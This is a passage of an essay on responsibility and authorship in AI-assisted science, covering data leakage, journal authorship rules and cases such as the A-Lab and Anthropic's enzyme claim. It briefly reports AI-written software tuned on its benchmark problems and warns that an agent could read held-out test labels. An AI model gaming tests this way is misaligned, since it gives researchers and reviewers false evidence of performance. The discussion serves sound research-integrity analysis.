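Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could answer for the prescription because they had long experience of the drug's effects. If Durán and Formanek are right, a user of AI can answer for a result in a similar way. She can describe the evidence that the process is reliable, and others can examine and dispute it. The strict conclusion that she must not publish would then be wrong, even when nobody can follow the steps that produced the result.

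Resnik and colleagues come close to this position. They compare agents to a car's fuel pump, which people repair or replace, but do not blame, when it fails. They also want papers to list the agents used, so that readers can judge how far to trust the parts that relied on them. Such a list makes sense only if readers can judge a tool by its reliability.

But establishing reliability takes expertise. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor explain in *Responsible AI for Research* that computational reliabilism requires the whole process of designing, installing and using a model to be reliable, not just its outputs. Most biologists can't assess how a company trained its language model. Mussgnug and colleagues summarise an argument by Federica Russo, Eric Schliesser and Jean Wagemans that non-experts must then look at other signs, such as whether the developers took care and whether their incentives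 favour reliability. These are the same conditions as for trusting a colleague, applied to the people who made the tool. They give a user some reason for confidence, but a careful developer with good incentives can still release a model that fails on the user's kind of data.

### When a good record does not carry over

A track record describes past cases, but a scientist usually wants to know about a new one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Roberts and colleagues trained a model on radiological images to predict how ill patients would become. Very sick patients were more often scanned lying down, so the model learned to treat lying down as a sign of severe disease. It would have looked reasonably accurate in tests on more images from the same hospitals, because the sickest patients there would still have been lying down, but it would have misled doctors at a hospital that scans everyone in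 the same position.

The tool builder's tests in the invented project had a similar weakness. She ran them on old plates that people had laid out, so they were evidence that the agent could analyse a sensible layout, but not that it could produce one.

For similar reasons, Nancy Cartwright and her coauthors, whom Mussgnug and colleagues also discuss, tie reliability to a particular purpose and context. The difficulty is greater in research than in most other work because laboratories often use AI to find something unlike what people have seen before. A model that predicts the properties of familiar molecules well may do badly on the unfamiliar one that the project was funded to find.

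A model's average accuracy can mislead even if the kind of cases it handles doesn't change. Suppose a model screens 1,000 approved drugs, ten of which would make the resistant bacteria vulnerable to penicillin again, and is right 95% of the time, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't. It will flag nine or ten of the drugs that work and about 50 of the 990 that don't, since 5% of 990 is 49.5. Of roughly 59 flagged drugs, only about one in six works. If a laboratory picks one of them and reports it as the finding of a "95% accurate" model, the drug probably doesn't work, even though the accuracy figure is correct.

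The system may also change. Resnik and colleagues propose giving each agent an identifier so that researchers can trace recurring errors to it. But they note that updates and further training keep altering these systems, and it is unclear when an updated agent still counts as the same one. A test from March may be weak evidence about the version a company offers under the same name in June.

None of this defeats computational reliabilism, since Durán and Formanek could reply that a process that fails on new cases was never reliable for those cases. But this reply makes the view harder to use, because the user has to show that the system is reliable for cases like hers, and she has to decide which cases those are before she knows the answer.

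### Data leakage

A careful user can test a system on cases with known answers and still get a meaningless score. The most common cause is data leakage, in which information from the test cases influences a model's training or the choices people make while building it. The test is then like an exam for which the student has already seen some of the answers.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, gives an example with 50 cases, half with one label and half with the other, and 5,000 predictors for each case. The cases could be patients, half of whom responded to a drug, and the predictors could be measurements of gene activity. In the example, however, the predictors are random numbers unrelated to the labels. No method can do better than guessing on new cases, so the true error rate is 50%.

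An analyst who does not know this might reasonably start by keeping only the 100 of the 5,000 predictors that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 50 cases. She then estimates the error by cross-validation, a standard way to test a model when data are scarce. She divides the cases into, say, five groups of ten, trains her classifier on four groups and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served once as the test. The classifier gives each test case the label of the training case that most resembles it on the 100 chosen predictors. Hastie and his coauthors simulated this procedure 50 times and found an average error of 3%.

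The error is in the first step. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random predictor and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14 (one divided by the square root of 50), so most of the 5,000 correlations are close to zero. But the analyst keeps only the most extreme 2%, which are more than two standard deviations from zero, at about 0.3 or beyond. These correlations arose by chance across all 50 cases, including the ten that she will later hold out as a test.

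Hastie and his coauthors checked this directly. In a random set of ten cases, the chosen predictors had an average correlation with the labels of about 0.28, when it should have been zero. That correlation is weak, but a hundred such predictors together are enough to identify nearly every label.

The remedy is to choose the predictors again in every round, using only the 40 training cases. The 100 chosen predictors still correlate with the outcome by chance in those cases, but in the ten held-out cases their average correlation falls to about zero, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

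The mistake is dangerous because the analyst did run a real cross-validation and can truthfully say so in her paper. A reader would see a sound method and an error of 3%. The true figure would emerge only if someone looked at the order of the steps or collected new cases.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, counted 294 papers in 17 fields affected by such mistakes. Their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its 2024 update. These figures combine the findings of researchers who looked for errors in their own fields, so they are not an estimate of how common leakage is. A field may be missing from the list because its methods are sound or because nobody has checked.

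In many of the cases, as in the textbook example, researchers select predictors or fill in missing values before they separate the test data. In others, the same patient or image appears in both the training and test sets. Sometimes a predictor reveals the outcome, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from a patient's use of drugs for it. Sometimes the test cases are unsuitable, as when a model meant to forecast the future is tested on data from before its training period.

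Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. Complex models had appeared to do far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

AI-written software can have the same fault. Marcin Polkowski used AI to produce popso, a program for optimisation problems, and advertised it as already solving more problems than two established programs. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Sophie Huiberts judges that popso is clearly tuned on the test problems, which in her view invalidates all of his benchmark results. She adds that new problems from the same generators would not fix the test, because problems from one generator have too much in common, so a proper test would need problems from a different source.

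An agent given the whole job may choose the predictors, train the model, run the test and write the summary, and the user may see only the summary. Telling the agent not to look at the test data is weak protection, so it is much better to keep the test labels where the agent cannot read them.

### What the user should be able to show

Journals mostly tell authors to verify AI output and leave the method to them. *AI and authorship*, a set of journal rules from September 2026, lists data, code, statistical claims and conclusions among the things authors must check. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes authors responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated content. An author can check a citation by looking it up, but it is less clear what these rules require for a prediction whose steps nobody can follow.

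Researchers can start by claiming no more than the evidence supports. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes authorship as authorising a paper as a fair representation of the evidence for its findings. A biologist can already stand behind the claim that AlphaFold predicts a certain pocket in a protein with a given confidence. She needs an experiment, or a strong record of accurate AlphaFold predictions on similar proteins, to claim that the protein has the pocket. Much of what Resnik's argument would keep out of journals could be published as predictions for others to test.

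A researcher who relies on a system's record should be able to say which version she used, which cases it was tested on, why those cases resemble hers, and how she kept the test cases out of every earlier choice. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form for this, the model info sheet, on which authors argue point by point that their test is free of leakage. Filling it in takes work, and an author can fill it in wrongly, but readers can find a mistake in the stated order of the steps, which they couldn't do from an error rate alone. Huiberts asks for similar detail in mathematics. She thinks that a sentence naming the model and the lemmas it proved assigns credit without describing a method, and that a proper account could easily fill a page.

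How strong the evidence must be depends on what happens if the result is wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this judgment, because they always have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. A drug flagged by a model needs little evidence to go into one more cheap experiment, but much more before a doctor gives it to a patient. By then, somebody should have tested it without relying on the model.

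Finally, the user has to be able to respond after publication. Resnik and colleagues say this includes answering questions about how to reproduce the work, sharing data and code, and correcting or retracting the paper if necessary. A scientist can do all of this for a system whose inner workings she doesn't understand, if she kept the records. In the invented project, those records would have been the plate layout, the script and all 44 control readings. Had the principal investigator published them with the paper, the second laboratory could have found the fault before running any plates.

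## Authorship when an AI did the work

In the invented project, the AI agent planned the experiment and drafted the paper, but the journal listed only people as authors. Authorship gives people credit, which counts towards jobs, promotions and grants, and it tells readers who is responsible for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* that anyone who gets the credit should also accept the responsibility. That was easier to arrange when only people did research, because an agent can now do much of the work that used to earn credit but cannot take responsibility for it.

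### What the rules require

The ICMJE sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them. As Levy summarises them, an author must:

1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work;
2. draft the paper or review its intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

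The agent in the invented project arguably met the first two criteria. It fails the fourth, because printing the words "I agree to be accountable" does not make a program accountable to anyone. It probably fails the third as well. Approving a version means consenting to its publication, and Resnik and colleagues hold that only someone who can choose according to their own values can give valid consent. The student collected the readings, which the ICMJE also counts as a contribution, but he qualifies as an author only if the group let him work on the text. In January 2026 the ICMJE (2026) added a section on the use of AI in publishing, with guidance for authors, reviewers and editors.

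The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers, also excludes AI as an author in *Authorship and AI tools* because AI cannot take responsibility. COPE adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. This second reason could stop applying if the law came to treat AI systems as persons, as it treats corporations. Resnik and colleagues reply that legal standing would not settle an ethical question. They point out that US patent law does not recognise corporations as inventors, although corporations have had legal rights for more than 130 years.

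The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, requires every author to be an identifiable human who accepts accountability for the work.

### The argument from moral agency

Resnik and colleagues defend these rules with an argument about what an author has to be:

1. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work.
2. Only a moral agent can take moral responsibility.
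3. A moral agent understands its duties and is motivated to fulfil them.
4. Current AI research agents neither understand duties in this way nor have that motivation.
5. So no current AI research agent can be an author.

They illustrate the second premise with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is responsible for it because the parent had a duty to supervise. On this view, if an agent drops eight control wells, the scientists who deployed it are responsible in the same way.

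The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. It relies on a lack of evidence that agents have traits such as a body, consciousness, a personal history and emotions like guilt. Guilt might make someone check a calculation twice, but it is hard to see why an author needs a body. Resnik and colleagues accept that later systems might qualify, but they don't think this should change how journals treat current ones, just as a child can't vote now merely because she will be able to as an adult.

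Journals can exclude AI from authorship on grounds of accountability alone, without a theory of consciousness. Even if a model understood its duties as an author, the company that owns it could withdraw it before any reader asked about the paper, and sanctions would not affect it as they do people. For example, arXiv, the server where many mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review, can penalise people who submit AI output they have not checked.

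If the agent cannot answer for the work, the scientists who use it must. Resnik and colleagues say these scientists have a duty to oversee the agent throughout the project, disclose what it did, and answer questions after publication. Resnik and colleagues argue that efficiency should not come at the expense of accountability and rigour, even though some scientists will object that constant oversight defeats the purpose of a system that works alone. The duties also depend on each other, since a principal investigator who has not overseen an agent will struggle to answer questions about its work.

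The duty to disclose can be hard to fulfil. Resnik and colleagues want a paper to state the agent's precise contributions, name, version and training data. The principal investigator in the invented project wrote a one-sentence disclosure. She could easily have added more about the plate layout and the script, but she could not have described a commercial model's training data if the company had not published it.

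### Levy's objection

Levy rejects the first premise. He agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but says many human authors can't either. A doctor at one site of an international trial may have expertise nobody else on the team has and still be unable to judge the rest of the study. If the ICMJE's fourth criterion requires authors to vouch for the accuracy of everything, a large collaboration may have no authors. If it requires only that they can get questions investigated, an administrator who took no part in the research could meet it.

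Levy thinks journals will have to change how they handle authorship. They could drop accountability and credit anyone or anything that makes a substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems already qualify. They could enforce the ICMJE's criteria strictly and give everyone who falls short a lesser status, which he calls "authorship-lite". Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution. Levy considers the last option the least disruptive, because most people who now count as authors would keep that status. AI systems would still not qualify, because they cannot take responsibility even for their own contributions.

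Resnik and colleagues reply that someone must be responsible when nobody can reproduce the data or an analysis turns out to be flawed. This is a good reason to require someone to answer for every paper, but it doesn't follow that every author must answer for all of it. Levy can accept the weaker requirement. In a blog post, *AI Authorship*, he proposed that papers should have some human authors, at least for now, and should also acknowledge an AI whose contribution would have earned a person authorship.

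A better reply starts from the fact that each physicist in Hardwig's 99-author experiment could at least defend her own part, so somebody answered for nearly all of it. Levy is right that this sometimes fails, for instance when many people have modified a scientific model over decades and nobody can retrace the changes. But when an AI does part of the work, nobody answers for that part unless a person takes responsibility for it. A user can ask an AI to explain its proof and may get a good explanation, but no one can hold the AI accountable for it. Levy's objection is therefore a good argument for rewriting the ICMJE's fourth criterion but a weak one for listing AI systems as authors.

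### Whether a human byline misleads

Another objection is that naming only people as authors can be dishonest. If an agent did most of the intellectual work, readers will probably credit those people with ideas they did not have. Journals already condemn this when the missing author is human, as when a company pays a ghostwriter to draft a paper and a professor signs it.

Resnik and colleagues reject the comparison to ghostwriting because it assumes that an AI has the rights of a person. They are right that leaving a model off a paper does not wrong the model. But ghostwriting also misleads readers, and it harms a rival who loses a job to someone who did not write their own papers. It does both whether the ghostwriter is a person or an AI.

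Some papers may have no eligible authors, because an agent did nearly everything and the people involved only read the draft. Resnik and colleagues would require those people to contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, repeat an experiment or propose another interpretation.

Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Authorship Without Writing*, are more lenient. They compare a scientist who uses a language model to a senior author, who may guide a project and vouch for it without writing a word. They conclude that journals should either recognise such use of AI as legitimate or fundamentally revise their criteria. The comparison is fair for credit, since laboratory heads have long received it for work they mostly supervised. It is less convincing for responsibility. Unlike a laboratory head, a scientist who supervised only a model can't call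 in a student who ran the analysis.

Most of the dishonesty disappears if the paper describes who and what did each part. Pennock has argued since 1996 for a list of roles modelled on film credits. In American Scientist (2024), he suggests naming an AI there as film credits name camera equipment. Robert Braun's CRediT-AI, described in IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, would have authors specify where AI shaped their own contributions. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* proposes four levels (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer), each with its own form of credit. Levels are harder to apply than a plain description because one agent can pass through several in a single project, as the invented agent did.

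Disclosure has limits even when authors take it seriously. A hiring committee reading a list of publications sees the authors' names but not the statement on AI. If journals demand a statement for every spelling correction, readers will stop paying attention to the statements. Véronique Kiermer, the chief scientific officer of the publisher PLOS, made a similar point, according to Prothom Alo.

### A certifying author, or an AI as co-author

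Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, thinks the definition of authorship may have to change. In remarks to the journal Science in autumn 2026, reported by Prothom Alo, he suggested that a paper produced with AI could have at least one human "certifying author" who would verify the final results. His 2025 conference talk, *Doing ethics with AI*, considers a language model in a role like a junior author's.

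Certification has a precedent in medicine, where some journals ask for a guarantor who takes responsibility for the whole paper. Levy's article names him as its guarantor, although he is the only author. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik similarly suggest that research teams have an "AI guarantor" who oversees the AI-assisted contributions and takes responsibility for their integrity.

Earp's proposal would make the byline more accurate, because nobody would mistake a certifier for the person who had the idea. It would require new rules, since someone who only checked a finished result would not meet the ICMJE's first criterion. It also doesn't settle what a certifier has to do. Resnik would say that she must understand the work, while a computational reliabilist might accept good evidence that the method is reliable. Careful checking can take weeks and earns less admiration than discovery, so certifiers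 will be tempted to sign without doing it, and an editor cannot easily tell whether they did. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, grants that Earp and his colleagues may be right to split authorship into parts, but he does not want editors to police it.

The alternative is to list the AI as a co-author and leave all the responsibility with the people. A physics paper from February 2026 came close to this. Four physicists had been stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that ChatGPT proposed an answer and a second OpenAI system proved it after 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing up the solution. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, joined them as a co-author. *What does generative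 AI mean for science?* (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett) says he did so "on behalf of" ChatGPT.

A human proxy can at least answer letters about the paper, but the physicists who had checked the calculations were the obvious people to defend them. The credit also goes to a company that sells the model. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, makes a sensible distinction between unreleased and released models. A company that uses an unreleased model to write a paper should list the people who worked on the model as authors. Once the model is released, it is a tool, and an outside researcher who uses it should disclose this but need not add the company as an author.

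### Two groups, one model and the same proof

In July 2026 two research groups gave the same model the same open problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. The problem concerns unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. A sender encrypts one bit, a 0 or a 1, in a string of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A thief intercepts the string without knowing the key, processes it however she can, and splits the result between two accomplices, Bob and Charlie, who cannot talk to each other. Both then learn the key and try to name the bit. They can both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance, so a secure scheme has to keep their chance of both being right very close to one half. Earlier schemes did not achieve this, ran too slowly or needed extra assumptions.

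Both papers used essentially the same scheme. The key tells the recipient which of three standard measurements to make on each qubit, or to skip that qubit. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the sender prepares the qubits so that the results multiply to +1 for a 0 and to −1 for a 1. With n qubits there are 4ⁿ − 1 keys, because a key cannot skip every qubit. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proves that Bob and Charlie are both right with a probability of at most

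½ + ½ √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)).

For 20 qubits this is about 50.05%.

The central idea of the proof is that if Bob and Charlie each guess unusually well, they must disagree often. Suppose the thief tosses a coin and sends the whole string to one of them. Whoever gets it reads the bit correctly and the other guesses, so each is right three quarters of the time. But the guess is wrong half the time, and then they disagree, so they are both right only half the time. The proof extends this to every possible way of dividing the string.

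Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how the two papers came about. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had heard the question in the same talk earlier that month. Ragavan ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for two hours at a time and redirected it between runs. In the early rounds it proved only weaker bounds, mostly with one family of methods. He pushed it towards a simpler kind of argument, and in the sixth round it found a complete proof. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the model with a system built at UCLA that helps AI models pursue and criticise possible solutions. They then refined and verified the output.

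Both papers credited the model with the core ideas and named only people as authors. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai have since merged them into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026). The three easily meet the ICMJE's criteria, because they chose the problem, directed or set up the search, checked the proof and revised the text.

It is less clear how much credit they deserve for the discovery. Although Ragavan's paper, read alone, suggests that his steering was decisive, the model may have been likely to find this proof under any competent direction. The other group worked quite differently and arrived at nearly the same scheme and proof, apart from one step. Ananth told Scientific American that he had been preparing himself for such an overlap, since everybody has access to the model. Not everyone has the same access, though. Ragavan thanks the UK AI Security Institute's alignment project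 and Jane Street, a trading firm, for supporting his subscriptions. Anne Broadbent, a cryptographer at the University of Ottawa, worries about "haves and have-nots", and says that AI can now do the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students.

Broadbent has a claim to credit too. Earlier in 2026, she and several collaborators had published a very similar scheme with far fewer keys, too few for the level of security the new papers prove. Just before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the scheme somewhere. Nobody can easily tell whether the model had worked it out afresh or reproduced it. Mossel (2026) explains in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that such questions are generally hard to settle because a model's training data and the record of its exchanges with the user remain hidden. The researchers had a duty to cite Broadbent's group either way, and Ananth could fulfil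 it because he knew the field. A less experienced user might have presented the scheme as new.

Adding GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to both bylines would not have helped with any of this. The model would have been a co-author of two competing papers on the same day, and readers would have learned less than they do from Ragavan's one-paragraph account of the six rounds. The label "certifying author" would suit all three researchers better, but it would understate what they did, because choosing a good question is also a contribution. In August, for *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) put both papers into their prompts and asked the model to prove a simpler scheme secure. It did, and it also found a second proof when they asked for one by a method they named. They credit the model with discovering the result and describe their own part as developing a conceptual understanding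 of why such schemes are secure.

Responsibility for errors is easier to assign than credit. Ragavan's abstract states that he is "fully accountable for the correctness of this paper", and all three authors, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, answer for the merged version. They cannot treat the agreement between the two groups as independent confirmation, because the same model could have made the same mistake twice. A formal proof of the main security claims is better evidence. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. AI wrote the Lean code too, which matters little for the steps the program checks, but people still have to make sure that the definitions in the code match what cryptographers mean by unclonable encryption. The code also does not cover the claim that the scheme runs efficiently.

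## Developers who test and report on their own systems

Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai did not build the OpenAI model that found their encryption proof. If the proof had failed, they would have lost a paper and OpenAI would have lost very little. But when one organisation builds a research AI, uses it and announces what it found, every discovery is also evidence that the product works. This is a conflict of interest, because whoever judges the result stands to gain from one of the possible answers. The conflict exists even if everyone involved is honest and the result is correct.

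### Bias, access and circularity

Developers' judgement can be biased even when nobody fakes data. Developers who hope for a success will probably look harder for mistakes in a failure, and they may announce only the runs that went well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain how selective reporting could distort the record of AI-written papers. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many of them to conferences and report only the acceptances. If each paper had a 20% chance of getting in, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. Readers therefore need to know how many papers were submitted. For Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, they know that three papers went to a workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

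Outsiders may be unable to check even a scrupulous developer's claims. They usually can't see a company's training data, prompts or failed runs, and sometimes they can't use the model at all. This makes false claims hard to expose and leaves an honest company unable to prove that its claims are true.

Evaluation becomes circular when a model grades a model. In the AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026), researchers who evaluate generative AI point out that people now also use it as an evaluation tool, to classify text and label data. A grader trained on much the same text as the system it grades may mark the same wrong answer as correct. An outside evaluator with no conflict of interest would have this problem too if she used the same kind of grader.

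Forbidding developers to study their own systems would still be a mistake. Like the tool builder in the invented project, they know their systems' weak points, and they can also read the complete logs and repair the system between experiments.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder led the team that built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. In 2023 they and their colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

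*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory worked. The targets came from a database of computed materials, and calculations predicted that each would be stable or nearly stable. For each target, a model trained on published recipes used similar known materials to propose up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model proposed a heating temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product.

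When the target made up half of the product or less, another algorithm proposed a new recipe. It recorded which pairs of substances reacted and avoided routes on which an intermediate product left too little energy to drive the last step. The first route to one target, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, passed through two compounds that left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for the final reaction. The algorithm found a route that left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%.

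The A-Lab used X-rays to identify the substances in the powder it had made. The regular layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each crystalline substance produces its own set of peaks, and a mixture produces overlapping sets. Two models trained on known crystal structures estimated which substances were present and in what amounts. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its target substances, so the team simulated patterns from their computed structures. A program then checked the models' estimates by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A different mixture may fit about as well, so a good fit does not prove that the substances were identified correctly.

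In 2024 Josh Leeman and colleagues reviewed the reported products and concluded, according to Chemistry World, that no new materials had been discovered. They thought automated refinement was not yet reliable enough to identify a new compound. They also objected that the predicted structures gave every element its own fixed positions. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and the disordered version may be a compound that chemists already know. By their count, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

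The A-Lab's developers answered the criticism in the journal itself. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one of the 41 reported successes because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work, which confirmed 36 of the other 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The count therefore fell from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57, or 63%. The one-sentence summary above the article in a public archive still gives the number of novel compounds as 41.

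The correction addresses the doubts about identification better than the doubts about novelty. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as a success if it forms either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. By that definition, the A-Lab could have made all 36 targets without discovering anything. Making most of the materials people ask for is a different achievement from finding dozens of unknown ones, but it was still difficult. Robots chose and carried out 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target.

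The misunderstanding about novelty probably arose partly from the team's dual role as developers and testers. To judge whether a system can handle unfamiliar cases, a developer has to check whether a compound was in its training data, but a chemist who reads the word "novel" in *Nature* wants to know whether anyone has made the compound before. The team could have avoided the confusion by asking a crystallographer with no stake in the A-Lab to read the draft as a chemist would.

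Being developers also helped them explain why most of the remaining 17 targets had failed. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the failures, so the team ground up those samples by hand and heated them further, which produced two more of the compounds. They traced the failure of YbMoO₄ to something an outside critic would have had trouble finding, a poor choice in the database's calculations that had made a competing oxide look less stable than it is.

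### The enzyme claim

Anthropic made a larger claim for its model on 23 September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and one of its first results, which it attributed to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial immune system with a distinctive array of repeated DNA, and biologists turned it into the best-known tool for editing genes.

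Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and cut some 3,500 candidates down to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. It counted them, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description. The scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. Biologists already knew the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is its arrangement with the repeats and a partner gene. Anthropic calls this arrangement ART.

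Nobody knows yet what ART does, and Anthropic published the work before peer review. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote that it suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and that shares in gene-editing companies fell. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

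A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already made essentially the same finding. He also says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. According to his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times' reporting, he first came across the enzymes in 2022. His group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement by analysing data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude.

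Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. All of this is compatible with Mestre's account of his own work, because he had not published it. He says he cannot show that Anthropic took anything, and he thinks it more likely that people contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

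Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, partly supports this suspicion. He notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and the lead author used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Choosing this family of enzymes was itself a scientific judgement. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London is more impressed, because Claude had to decide for itself what was interesting in the data.

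Anthropic has made one claim about biology and another about Claude, and the evidence for them differs greatly in quality. Any competent group can search the public databases for the repeats and redo the laboratory work. To judge how much Claude did by itself, the group would also need the full prompts, the earlier searches that led nowhere and a record of what the scientists already suspected. Only Anthropic has all of these, and it sells Claude. Confirming the claim about biology would therefore not settle the claim about Claude.

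The case also involves a conflict of interest that the A-Lab did not have. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a version of its model for researchers, and its laboratory now competes with the scientists who use it. Even if the company keeps their data strictly separate from its own research, they cannot check that it does. According to The Insider, Mestre is winding down the projects he was running with Claude, and Finkelstein expects that many scientists will hesitate to enter unpublished results. A developer that does research in its customers' field therefore has a responsibility to let someone outside the company check that their data is kept separate.

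### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones, which makes the company developer, user and research subject at once. Anthropic tried to measure this use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

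Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

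*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at its figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate Claude model then assigned the level of AI involvement.

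The grading is circular, and the result could depend heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose 90% of the work was at these two levels, and the grader mistook one in ten cases of collaboration for leadership. A reported leadership share of 26% would then mean a true share of about 19%. If the grader mistook one in four, the true share would be about 5%. The low figure for February is some evidence against an error that large, provided Claude was already collaborating on much of the work then and Anthropic graded both months in the same way. The trend is therefore probably more reliable than the 26% figure.

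Anthropic has an interest in a high number because it sells Claude, and perhaps also because rapid automation supports its call for a slower pace of development. To its credit, it disclosed that its own models had done the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Even an accurate index would measure only who did the work, not the quality of the research.

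Other companies have disclosed less. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but did not mention this in the 81-page document it published about Sol's abilities and risks.

Some of this automated work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of the field includes an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A program scored the agents by how well the strong model performed after training, and the agents reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison.

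This kind of scoring avoids the circularity in Anthropic's index because no model has to give an opinion. But it works only for problems that people have already reduced to a number. Much alignment research consists of deciding what to measure, so automated alignment researchers could score very well and still leave most of that work to people.

### An independent test with unpublished papers

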